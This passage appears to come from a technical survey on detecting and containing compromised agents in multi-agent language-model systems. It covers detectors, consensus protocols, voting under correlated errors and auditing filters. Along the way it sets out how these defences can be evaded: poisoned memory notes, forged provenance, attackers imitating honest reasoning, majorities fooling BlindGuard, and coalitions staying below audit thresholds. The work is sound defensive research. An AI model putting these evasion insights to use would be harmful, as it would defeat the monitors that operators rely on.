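1. A small language model embeds the messages, which means that it converts each text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each agent gets a vector for what it has said so far, and each link gets one for the messages sent along it.
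2. The graph neural network passes information along the links, layer by layer, as in the example above.
3. A final formula turns each agent's vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The program cuts the outgoing links of the suspects, so the other agents don't receive their messages in the next round.

The links help because a wrong answer with a plausible reason may look ordinary on its own, but it stands out more if seven teammates have just given the agent good reasons for a different answer.

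Wang and colleagues trained the detector on simulated discussions in which they told certain agents to mislead the others, so they knew the correct label for every agent. Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, including through ordinary mistakes. In a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, 29% answered common-sense questions wrongly before any discussion. After three rounds, the rate was 46% without a defence and 27.5% with G-Safeguard, so the defended discussion did not increase wrong answers overall.

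G-Safeguard did not always help. When the attack came through tools and the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, another old model, the attack success rate after three rounds was three to eight percentage points higher with the detector than without it in all four graph layouts tested.

### The computation in one round

Suppose the graph has n agents and E one-way links, and each vector has d numbers. In one layer, combining the vectors that arrive along the links takes on the order of Ed multiplications. Multiplying each agent's vector by a d × d table of learned weights takes nd² more. With L layers and a final score for each agent, the total is on the order of L(Ed + nd²) + nd. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for G-Safeguard.

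The total grows in proportion to n if each agent receives messages from a fixed number of others, since E does too, but it grows quadratically if each agent receives messages from all the others, since E is then n(n−1). In that case the quadratic term, Ed, starts out small and reaches nd² only when each agent receives messages from d others, which is 512 in the table.

| Multiplications per layer | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
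|---|---|---|---|
| Five incoming links per agent | 2.6 million | 26.5 million | 265 million |
| Every possible link | 2.7 million | 31.3 million | 774 million |

Running two layers of a graph neural network on 1,000 fully linked agents takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, fewer than a language model with eight billion parameters needs to read one token. Some graph neural networks also multiply every link's vector by a d × d matrix, which would raise the total to about 520 billion, or about as many as the language model needs to read 65 tokens. If each agent sent every other agent a 200-token reply, the agents would together read almost 200 million tokens in the same round.

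Embedding the text takes more computation than running the graph neural network, but the embedding model is usually far smaller than the models the agents run on. The detector embeds one text per agent if each agent sends the same reply to all its neighbours, but the number of texts grows with the number of links if agents write to each neighbour separately.

Miao and colleagues timed a similar detector. Three rounds took 0.53 minutes on average without it and 0.56 minutes with it, about 6% longer. They do not give the number of agents, so the measurement does not show how the delay grows as agents are added.

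### From 8 agents to 80

Training on large teams takes a lot of computation, since a fully linked team of 80 agents exchanges 113 times as many messages per round as a team of 8. Wang and colleagues therefore trained G-Safeguard on teams of 8 and applied it, unchanged, to larger ones. They could do this because a graph neural network uses the same learned weights for every agent and link, however many there are.

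| Agents | Attack success rate before discussion, undefended | After three rounds, undefended | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25.93% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 26.66% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 0% | 23.00% | 3.50% |
| 65 | 9.62% | 50.77% | 11.54% |
| 80 | 0.31% | 22.81% | 2.19% |

The detector did not get steadily worse as teams grew. Its weakest result was with 65 agents, but that test was harder because almost 10% of the undefended agents were wrong before exchanging any messages. Over three rounds, the error rate rose by 41 percentage points without the defence and by fewer than 5 with it.

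These five tests are good evidence that a detector can work on a team ten times the size of those it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it can work on a thousand agents. If a network averages the incoming vectors, one attacker among 7 neighbours makes up 14% of the average, but one among 999 makes up only 0.1%. A network can learn to give some messages more weight than others, but training on 8 agents includes no examples of one bad message among hundreds. Wang and colleagues also report no running times, so their claim of scalability is based only on how well the detector protects larger teams.

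### Training without examples of attacks

A detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on agents with misleading instructions and then tested it on agents with false memories. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard scored 60% to 64%, compared with 94% to 96% when it had been trained on false memories.

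Their own detector, BlindGuard, trains only on conversations between honest agents. It describes each agent by three vectors: one for its own reply, an average for its neighbours and an average for the whole team. During training, the program picks some agents at random and adds noise to their reply vectors, in a random direction and 80% as long as the original vector. A neural network then learns to combine the three vectors into one, placing honest agents close together and noisy ones far away. Real attackers should also end up far from the rest if their messages differ enough from normal ones.

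In the same test with false memories, BlindGuard's AUC was 73% to 79%. It did worse than G-Safeguard on attacks that G-Safeguard was trained on. For instance, when misleading instructions spread through a chain of agents, the attack success rate was 42% without a defence, 24% with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard.

To score agents, BlindGuard compares every agent with every other. Let uᵢ be agent i's final vector, scaled to length 1. The similarity of agents i and j is the dot product uᵢ·uⱼ, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An agent's suspicion score is minus its average similarity to the whole team:

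s(i) = −(uᵢ·u₁ + uᵢ·u₂ + … + uᵢ·uₙ) / n

Computed like this, the scores take on the order of n²d multiplications. Miao and colleagues propose to reduce this for large teams with approximate methods, such as comparing clusters of agents. No approximation is necessary, however, because uᵢ appears in every term and can move outside the sum:

s(i) = −uᵢ·m, where m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The program can compute the average vector m once and compare each agent with it. Suppose two agents have the vector (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1). Then m is (2/3, 1/3), and the scores are −2/3, −2/3 and −1/3, the same as in the pairwise calculation. The third agent has the highest score, so it is the most suspicious. For 1,000 agents with 512 numbers each, the comparisons take about 512,000 multiplications instead of 512 million.

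In a fully linked team, a similar shortcut gives the neighbours' average, because the sum of the neighbours' vectors is the team's total minus the agent's own vector. BlindGuard's computation can therefore grow linearly with the number of agents even when every agent writes to every other.

The short formula also shows a weakness in BlindGuard, which treats the team's average as normal. Suppose the honest agents all share one vector and the compromised agents all share another. The compromised agents get the higher scores only while they are in the minority. Once they and the agents they have persuaded make up more than half of the team, BlindGuard would flag the honest agents instead.

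### Repairing agents, memories and past messages

*INFA-Guard* shows that agents that already believe an attacker, which it calls infected, keep spreading the attack even after the attacker is cut off. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11 percentage points higher for false memories and 30 points higher for attacks through tools when a defence dealt only with the original attackers than when it also treated the infected agents.

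INFA-Guard therefore estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents. It keeps all the links between agents. Copying works well when all agents do the same job, but in a coding team it could replace the only reviewer with another programmer. If the copied agent is itself compromised, the copy will be too.

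INFA-Guard also uses the fact that an infection must have come from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbours, is far from any suspected attacker and isn't becoming more suspicious, the detector treats it as a false alarm. This check helps in a sparse graph, but in a fully linked team all agents are neighbours, so the check rules out nobody once the detector suspects at least one agent.

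Attacks can also travel through stored notes. An agent might save a note that a certain shortcut has always worked, and another agent might read it several tasks later, when the attacker is no longer sending messages. The communication graph does not show that path. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks a note when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when a different agent reuses it. The checks are fixed rules about a note's wording, origin and history, with no neural network. The number of checks grows with memory use rather than with the number of agent pairs.

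The check on entry to shared memory mattered most. Xiong and colleagues measured the share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned note. On a benchmark with long user histories, removing this check raised that share from 0.9% to 14.5%. A single check there protects every agent that might later read the note, however many there are. But MAPLE-Guard also relied on learning after each task whether the answer was correct, which a deployed system often can't know. In another test, removing that feedback raised the share of damaged answers from 0.1% to 16.3%.

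*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs earlier parts of the conversation. Its graph has a point for each agent in each round, so three rounds with 100 agents give 300 points. A graph neural network scores the points, and a language model starts from the most suspicious ones and traces how the attack may have spread. The program then corrects the source, for example by cleaning a memory, and reruns every later step that depended on it. In a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, this reduced the attack success rate from 52% to 16%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 27% and INFA-Guard to 30%.

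The number of replies PropGuard has to rerun depends on the graph. If it finds the source in the first of three rounds of a one-way chain, at most five later replies depend on it. In a fully linked team of 100 agents, all 200 replies in the second and third rounds do. Rerunning them would increase the number of model calls by about two thirds, and the proportion would be the same for 1,000 agents.

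### Why a defended system can use fewer tokens

Cutting an agent's outgoing links reduces the number of tokens the other agents read. If 20 agents each send a 200-token reply to all the others, they read 76,000 tokens per round in total. Cutting the outgoing links of three suspects removes 57 of the 380 one-way links and saves 11,400 tokens, or 15%. If the detector uses no language-model tokens of its own, the defended system uses fewer tokens than the undefended one.

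Blocking notes has the same effect because blocked notes never enter an agent's prompt. Xiong and colleagues measured 35.0% fewer tokens with MAPLE-Guard than without a defence on one benchmark and 27.8% fewer on another. They ran only five tasks per benchmark, with eight agents, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Saving tokens by cutting off agents is not evidence of good detection, because cutting off three honest agents saves as many tokens as cutting off three attackers. The number of links is also not the only influence on token use. In a test with false memories, the agents read 35% fewer tokens under *INFA-Guard*, which keeps all the links, than under G-Safeguard.

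*INFA-Guard* also compares the tokens the defences use, as a percentage of the agents' own. G-Safeguard used none. INFA-Guard stayed below 10% for both reading and writing, mostly because it rewrites only suspicious replies. Inspector, in which a language model reviews the agents' messages, used 227.1% for reading and 74.9% for writing. If the share of infected agents stays roughly constant as a team grows, INFA-Guard's percentages could too, because each rewrite reads the messages the infected agent received.

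### What the tests with larger teams measured

Several of these studies tested larger teams, and the table shows their results after three rounds. BlindGuard and INFA-Guard measure attack success rate the same way as G-Safeguard, while MAPLE-Guard measures the share of answers damaged by poisoned notes.

| Defence | Agents | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 20 | 29.5% | 5.6% |
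| BlindGuard | 50 | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| INFA-Guard | 20 | 20.9% | 9.1% |
| INFA-Guard | 50 | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| MAPLE-Guard | 30 | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| MAPLE-Guard | 50 | 24.3% | 21.8% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and the number of attackers differ. Miao and colleagues used three attackers in every test, so the compromised share fell from 15% in the team of 20 to 6% in the team of 50, which makes the larger test easier in one respect. Xiong and colleagues kept the share fixed, so their larger teams contained more attackers. That may partly explain why MAPLE-Guard removed only about a tenth of the damage in these tests but nearly all of it in some tests with eight agents.

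BlindGuard had a further advantage because it always flagged exactly three agents, whereas a real defender does not know how many are compromised. When Miao and colleagues limited BlindGuard to two flags, the attack success rate in one test with exam questions rose from 27% to 34%. Flagging every agent whose score passed a fixed threshold worked about as well as flagging exactly three in some cases and worse in others. In a star-shaped team with false memories, for example, the attack success rate was 15.7% with the threshold and 9.3% with exactly three flags. If an attacker controlled 100 of 1,000 agents, a limit of three flags would leave at least 97 of them active.

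SAIGuard's tests, like G-Safeguard's, stopped at 80 agents. Measuring both protection and running time at several hundred agents would be more informative than another test at 50.

How well a defence works can depend more on the agents' underlying model than on the size of the team. Xiong and colleagues adapted G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard to teams with stored memory and attacked the teams with poisoned notes, which neither defence was designed to stop. With agents running Qwen3.5-122B, both defences reduced the damage on exam questions from 51% to about 8%. With Gemma 4 31B, the damage was 75% without a defence and 78% with either one.

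### False alarms in a large system

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest agents will flag about ten of every 1,000 in each round. If its errors are independent from round to round, it will cut off about 30 of the 1,000 at least once in three rounds. The chance of a round with no false alarms is about 0.004%.

Whether a flag is useful depends on how many agents are compromised. The table assumes the detector catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

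| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags per round, if 3 agents are compromised | 0.07 | 0.97 | 9.97 |
| Share of flags that are correct, if 3 agents are compromised | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| Share of flags that are correct, if 10% are compromised | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With three compromised agents among a thousand, about four out of five flags would be wrong. A person could check the 13 or so suspects, but a program that cuts links automatically would mostly isolate honest agents. Limiting wrongful flags to one every ten rounds would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent checks of honest agents with no errors.

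A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic, because BlindGuard's AUC was around 80% in many tests. If the scores of honest and compromised agents follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 80% means that a threshold flagging 1% of honest agents catches only about 13% of compromised ones. Catching more requires a lower threshold, which raises the false-alarm rate above 1%.

Miao and colleagues tested whether BlindGuard harms a team that nobody is attacking. On one set of questions, the team was right 90% of the time without BlindGuard and between 88.3% and 90% with it. On another set, the team was always right with or without it. These agents all answered the same question, so the team could lose a few without much harm, but a coding team that loses its only reviewer cannot finish its work. Wrongly cutting off agents can also lower the graph's r-robustness, and with it the number of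 compromised neighbours that the remaining agents can withstand.

One case shows how a false alarm can look like success. In a star-shaped team, where all messages pass through a central agent, BlindGuard missed a compromised outer agent and wrongly flagged the honest central agent. Cutting the central agent's outgoing links stopped the attacker's wrong answer from spreading, but it also stopped every honest agent's answer from reaching the others. The attack success rate does not reflect this lost communication if the agents' original answers were correct.

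### Attackers that behave normally

No theorem limits how many compromised agents these detectors may miss in the worst case, or how many honest ones they may flag. They provide statistical assurance against the attacks used to test them. By contrast, the filtering rule W-MSR provably withstands a stated number of compromised neighbours on a suitable graph, whatever they send.

Most of the attackers followed fixed instructions and did not try to avoid detection. Miao and colleagues also tested a more careful attacker, which knew the correct answer and imitated the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong answer. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, which is encouraging, but this attacker had no access to the detector's scores. An attacker that could try many messages and keep those with low scores would be a harder test.

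The errors that Miao and colleagues examined suggest how such an attacker might succeed. One question asked for the probability that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. Some compromised agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible doubts, for example that a teacher's mood might matter. Some honest agents triggered false alarms because they used an unusual format or made an extra assumption. BlindGuard measures how unusual a message is, which in both cases was a poor guide to whether its sender was compromised.

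MAPLE-Guard depends on accurate records of where each note came from, so an attacker who can forge those records may get past its checks. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard need at least one round of dialogue before they can act. In a fully linked team, every agent may have read the attacker's first message by then, and the damage that follows depends on how fast the attack spreads. If a reviewer merges dangerous code during that round, cutting the attacker's links afterwards does not remove it.

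## Experiments in which language-model agents check one another

Agents can judge each message themselves before acting on it, without a separate detector. The number of model calls can then grow linearly with the number of agents, but the amount of text they read grows with the number of links between them. Adding more checkers to a vote also helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

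In PBFT and HotStuff, ordinary code checks the votes without using any tokens, and any two honest machines get the same result. A language model has to read the text to decide whether an answer is correct or a code change is safe, and two honest agents may reach different verdicts. In an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), eight honest evaluators running different models gave the same correct answer to an exam question scores from 19 to 100 out of 100.

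### Agreeing on a number

Language-model agents can fail to agree even when they have no reason to prefer one answer to another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* by asking groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw all the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop while all the honest agents held the same number, and at least one honest agent had started with that number.

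In 600 runs without any attacker, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. The agents ran two small models from 2025. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so current models might do much better. Most failures were timeouts after 50 rounds. Each agent makes two model calls per round, one to propose and one to vote, so a group of 16 that times out has used 1,600 calls without reaching a decision.

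Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones running the larger model. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse, even though it could not send different numbers to different agents. Under the 3f + 1 bound, a suitable protocol could withstand three. The malicious agents rarely led the group to a bad number, but they kept it from finishing. When there were no malicious agents, warning the larger model that some might exist lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

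When agents must agree on a number, a few lines of ordinary code can fix most of this problem. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using a small model that is now old. With two malicious agents, the honest ones agreed in 1 run out of 10. They agreed in all 10 when a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before the agents saw them, much as the W-MSR filtering rule does. Removing six from each end also worked with up to four malicious agents. However, these attackers did not know about the filter and pushed towards extreme values. An attacker that stayed within the range of honest proposals could get past it. The filter also works only on values that can be sorted, so it can't be used for essays or code changes.

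### Filtering answers by score

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, make text sortable by having each agent score the answers it receives. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, has five steps:

1. Answer: each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. Broadcast: it sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. Score: it scores each answer it receives, after an instruction to solve the problem independently first.
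4. Filter: among the answers that it scored below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. Refine: it reads the remaining answers with their scores and either improves its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two per round, one to score all the answers together and one to refine its own, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls in total. With three rounds, each agent makes 7 calls, which comes to 49 calls for 7 agents and 7,000 for 1,000 agents.

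But the calls get longer as neighbours are added. In each round, an agent reads every neighbour's answer once to score it and, unless the filter discards that answer, again to refine its own. The table assumes 200-token answers, three rounds and no discarded answers. In the sparse graph, seven agents are all linked to one another, and each remaining agent is linked to four of those seven. Lee and colleagues use this construction because it is 4-robust at any size, which is enough for F = 3.

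| | 7 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 49 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Tokens read, every possible link | 50,400 | 11.9 million | 1.2 billion |
| Tokens read, sparse graph | 50,400 | 0.94 million | 9.6 million |

The sparse graph avoids quadratic growth but tolerates only a fixed number of attackers. With 1,000 agents, the seven central agents have an average of about 570 neighbours each, and no more than three of each central agent's neighbours may be compromised.

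Even the number of calls grows linearly with the number of agents only if one call can score every answer. The scoring prompt that Lee and colleagues published takes one answer at a time. If each score needs a separate call, a fully linked system would need about 180 calls for 7 agents and about 3 million for 1,000 agents.

### The guarantee depends on the scores

The protocol's guarantees require the graph to be (F + 1)-robust and each reliable agent to have at most F unreliable neighbours. An honest agent with a wrong answer counts as unreliable. Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues prove that discarding F answers per agent never splits the network into groups that cannot influence one another. They also prove that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer, including its own.

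The second guarantee concerns only scores, so it can hold even when the filter discards a correct answer and keeps a wrong one. Suppose F = 1 and a reliable agent scores its own answer 0.7. It scores one correct answer 0.9, another that uses an unfamiliar method 0.3, and a persuasive wrong answer from a compromised agent 0.8. The filter discards the correct answer scored 0.3 and keeps the wrong one scored 0.8. The guarantee still holds because both remaining scores are above 0.3. By contrast, W-MSR, which needs a (2F + 1)-robust graph, keeps the honest agents' numbers within their starting range whatever the attacker sends.

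### Confidence reported by the sender

The main comparison in these experiments was CP-WBFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Each agent reports an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0 to 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. This takes about n model calls for n agents, because each agent gives its answer and confidence in the same call and the remaining steps are arithmetic. In a second version, a small trained classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activations.

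Zheng and colleagues report that, with six of seven agents "Byzantine" and all of them linked, the second version led every agent to the correct answer. But those six agents ran a weaker model and did not lie about their confidence, so the result doesn't contradict the one-third limit, which concerns agents that may do anything. The test used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong.

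An agent that falsely claims full confidence can take over the group. Lee and colleagues tested this with a compromised agent that sent an answer to a different question and reported a confidence of 1. The table shows the accuracy of the four honest agents with the stronger model before and after six rounds in fully linked teams of seven.

| Mathematics benchmark | Compromised agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
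|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus was far better at resisting the lie, and on MATH-500 it also raised the accuracy of two honest agents with a weaker model from 42% to 55%. But on the two harder benchmarks, the strong agents would have done better without discussion. On HMMT, where they ran GPT-5.6 Sol, all four were right every time at the start, so a majority vote on the seven first answers would also have been right every time, with 7 model calls. Six rounds of checking took 91 calls by the formula and ended with 93% accuracy.

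Lee and colleagues tested only teams of seven and nine agents. An answer to the wrong question is easy to spot, so a plausible wrong answer, like the 0.8 in the example above, would be a harder test of the scores.

### A panel of evaluators

In Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer independently, and each evaluator agent gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logic. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluations. Each evaluation pulls on that point equally, however far away it is, so an extremely high score has no more influence than a moderately high one.

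With 10 workers and 9 evaluators, this takes 19 model calls, and the evaluators read 90 answers in total. In a system of 1,000 agents split evenly between the two roles, the evaluators would read 250,000 answers. Keeping only nine evaluators would reduce that total to about 9,000, but an attacker would then need to control only five agents to have a majority. In Jo and Park's tests, consensus took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were compromised, while in simulations of two leader-based designs, each bad leader added another attempt.

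The system is vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree. Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added compromised ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. With six compromised evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer, but with seven it chose the bad one, even though most evaluators were still honest. This is probably because the honest evaluators' scores varied somewhat, while the compromised evaluators gave identical scores. With the scores Jo and Park published, an ordinary median of each answer's total score would still have put an honest answer first, by 66 to 39. But neither kind of median corrects a mistake that most evaluators share. In the same example, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83 and a correct one got 56.

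Letting agents question one another uses far more tokens. *POIROT* (2026) measured token use among agents that investigate which of them caused a failure. Having every agent read its log, write a report and vote used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as having one model read the whole log. Adding a questioning phase raised this to 80 to 110 times as many in a system of twelve agents, because each exchange resent an agent's full context. The full procedure was more accurate than the single model in eight of nine comparisons, but the questioning phase contributed the least to that accuracy.

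### Running the same task several times

A simpler defence gives the same task to several agents and takes the most common answer. Running five copies of each of n agents takes 5n calls, so the overhead per agent stays constant as the system grows. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a job into small steps and runs each one five times. A program groups answers with similar meanings and selects the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the answers, the program adds more copies, up to 13.

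A majority vote among 2f + 1 copies gives the right answer even if f of them are wrong, so five copies can tolerate two errors. Patel and colleagues argue that 3f + 1 copies are unnecessary because model errors are accidents and the copies don't conspire. If an attacker controls two of the five, the other three must all be right for the vote to succeed. If each honest copy is independently wrong 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the vote then fails 14% of the time, compared with 0.12% when all five copies are honest.

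The figure of 0.12% is the probability that at least three of five independent copies are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

With 13 copies, the same calculation gives about one error in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million for their system, which is the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing. However, their appendix derives the error rates from this calculation, so the rates are not evidence of how often the system failed in practice.

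The formula assumes that the copies err independently. Patel and colleagues found that the errors of copies of one model had a correlation of 0.42, or 0.18 with more random sampling. Between different model families, the correlation was about 0.08. They model a correlation of ρ by assuming that all copies are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise they err independently. If p is the error rate of one copy and P is the error rate of a vote among independent copies, the vote's error rate is then (1 − ρ)P + ρp.

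| Copies, each wrong 5% of the time | Independent | Correlation 0.08 | Correlation 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.51% | 2.17% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.40% | 2.10% |

Even with different model families, 13 copies would make about 4,000 errors per million instead of 3.4, and adding more copies would hardly help. Patel and colleagues conclude that their design tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, but by their formula, 13 copies meet the Six Sigma standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

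### How often copies make the same mistake

Larger studies found even stronger correlations. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a typical correlation, ρ, of 0.906. N copies of a model are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at this correlation both 30 copies and 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1.10. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

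Discussion did not help either. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged, so an observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason.

Tests with yes-or-no decisions give similar results. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks that included reviewing code with planted faults. They estimated the correlation between the hidden judgements behind the votes, which is a different measure from the one above. This correlation had a mean of 0.84 and a median of 1.00 for repeated votes by one model, and was about 0.6 for models from different families. Under their statistical model, if each member is right 80% of the time, a committee of unlimited size would still be wrong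 about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.84 and 14% at 0.6.

Mixing models helps only modestly. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat its most accurate member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A developer may gain more by using the best model once than by polling many.

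Changing the number of votes needed for approval can also help, without any extra model calls. A reviewing committee might require four approvals out of five if merging dangerous code is much worse than rejecting safe code. Li and Hai chose these thresholds from the models' measured error rates and correlations, which reduced expected loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. Measuring those rates requires test cases with known answers, and an attacker may produce errors unlike those in the tests.

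Shared errors are a particular problem for Self-Anchored Consensus because it counts an honest agent with a wrong answer as unreliable. If all the agents are copies of one model, a question that the model usually gets wrong makes most of them unreliable at once. The number of unreliable neighbours can then exceed F even if the attacker controls no agents. Because the agents are copies, a message that persuades one to accept dangerous code is also likely to persuade those checking its work.

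## Experiments with checking only part of the activity

If a language model checks every action that agents take, the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of agents, but each check takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured an average of 8.15 checks and 47,800 tokens for one agent's run through a workplace task, so checking 1,000 such runs would take 47.8 million tokens. A defender can reduce this by running a filter that uses less compute before the language model check, by auditing at random, or by monitoring only chosen points. Filters reduce the compute needed per action, but the total still grows with the number of actions. Random audits can keep the total from growing, but only if the attack is widespread.

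### A cheap filter before a costly check

Zhang and colleagues' filter is ordinary code that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Some rules apply to a single action, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern. Others apply to a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out of the system. When a rule matches, a language model reads the agent's recent records and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

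The model that does the auditing, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also wrote the rules. It began with a single rule that forwarded every action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds it revised the rules and the auditor's instructions, using missed attacks and false alarms from 80 practice runs. A revision survived only if it raised this score, where C is the number of tokens per run and C₀ the number at the start:

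J = share of harmful runs caught − share of safe runs flagged − 0.1 × C/C₀

With a weight of 0.1, halving the tokens counts as much as catching another 5% of the harmful runs. The table shows results on 149 runs not used for tuning, 81 of them harmful.

| | Harmful runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action audited | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
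| Starting filter | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned filter | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter removed 69% of the tokens and caught 59 harmful runs, compared with 66 under full auditing. It missed ten runs that full auditing had caught. In five of them, the filter didn't forward the decisive action to the auditor. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant action but rated it too mildly. Full auditing also has more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts. If only malicious verdicts count, the two methods are about equal, at 61.7% and 63.0%.

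In these results, Zhang and colleagues counted a detection whenever the auditing model's provider refused to process a record, apparently because of its harmful content, even though the model had made no judgement. Without refusals, the tuned system's detection rate could be as low as 55.6% and full auditing's as low as 64.2%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since the tuned system flagged 24.2% of safe runs in an earlier validation set.

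The filter was also tested on two simulated multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker wrote to the agent that handles public messages and tried to obtain a vault key. In the other, a compromised agent asked an executor agent to run a command that would destroy a data store, and presented this as routine maintenance. Each system ran ten times under attack and ten times without. The auditor caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms, with or without the filter. The filter cut average token use per run from 72,200 to 13,100 in the first system and from 27,300 to 3,800 in the second.

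Most of that saving came from the runs without an attack. In the second system the filter forwarded nothing during those runs, so all ten audits took place in the attacked runs, at about 7,600 tokens each. If only one run in a hundred were under attack, the average would drop to 76 tokens per run. A company whose agents legitimately delete data every day would save much less, and the case studies did not include such work. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. Because the system counts suspicious verdicts separately for each agent, a coalition of three agents that each take one suspicious step would stay below the limit.

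### The queue at a single gate

A filter can also block messages itself. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) places small gates wherever text passes from a user, tool, memory or agent to the next agent. A gate converts each sentence into a vector and compares it with the vectors of 20 known attack phrases. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, the gate blocks the text. If it is between 0.42 and 0.60, the gate passes on only the first two sentences.

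One gate check takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The system also uses a language model, the verifier, to rate each worker's output five times. Each rating takes 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, about 350 to 500 times as long as a gate check. The verifier used 31% of all tokens when the agents ran GPT-5 and just over 60% when they ran either of two small open models, though all of these models are now old.

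Even a 5-millisecond check can cause a long delay if one gate has to check every message in turn. If 100 agents each send one message to every other agent, the gate needs about 50 seconds to check all 9,900 messages. The table shows the times for other numbers of agents and compares them with those of a verifier that makes five two-second calls per message.

| Time to check one round | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
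|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, every message | 0.45 s | 50 s | 83 minutes |
| One gate per receiving agent | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 5 s |
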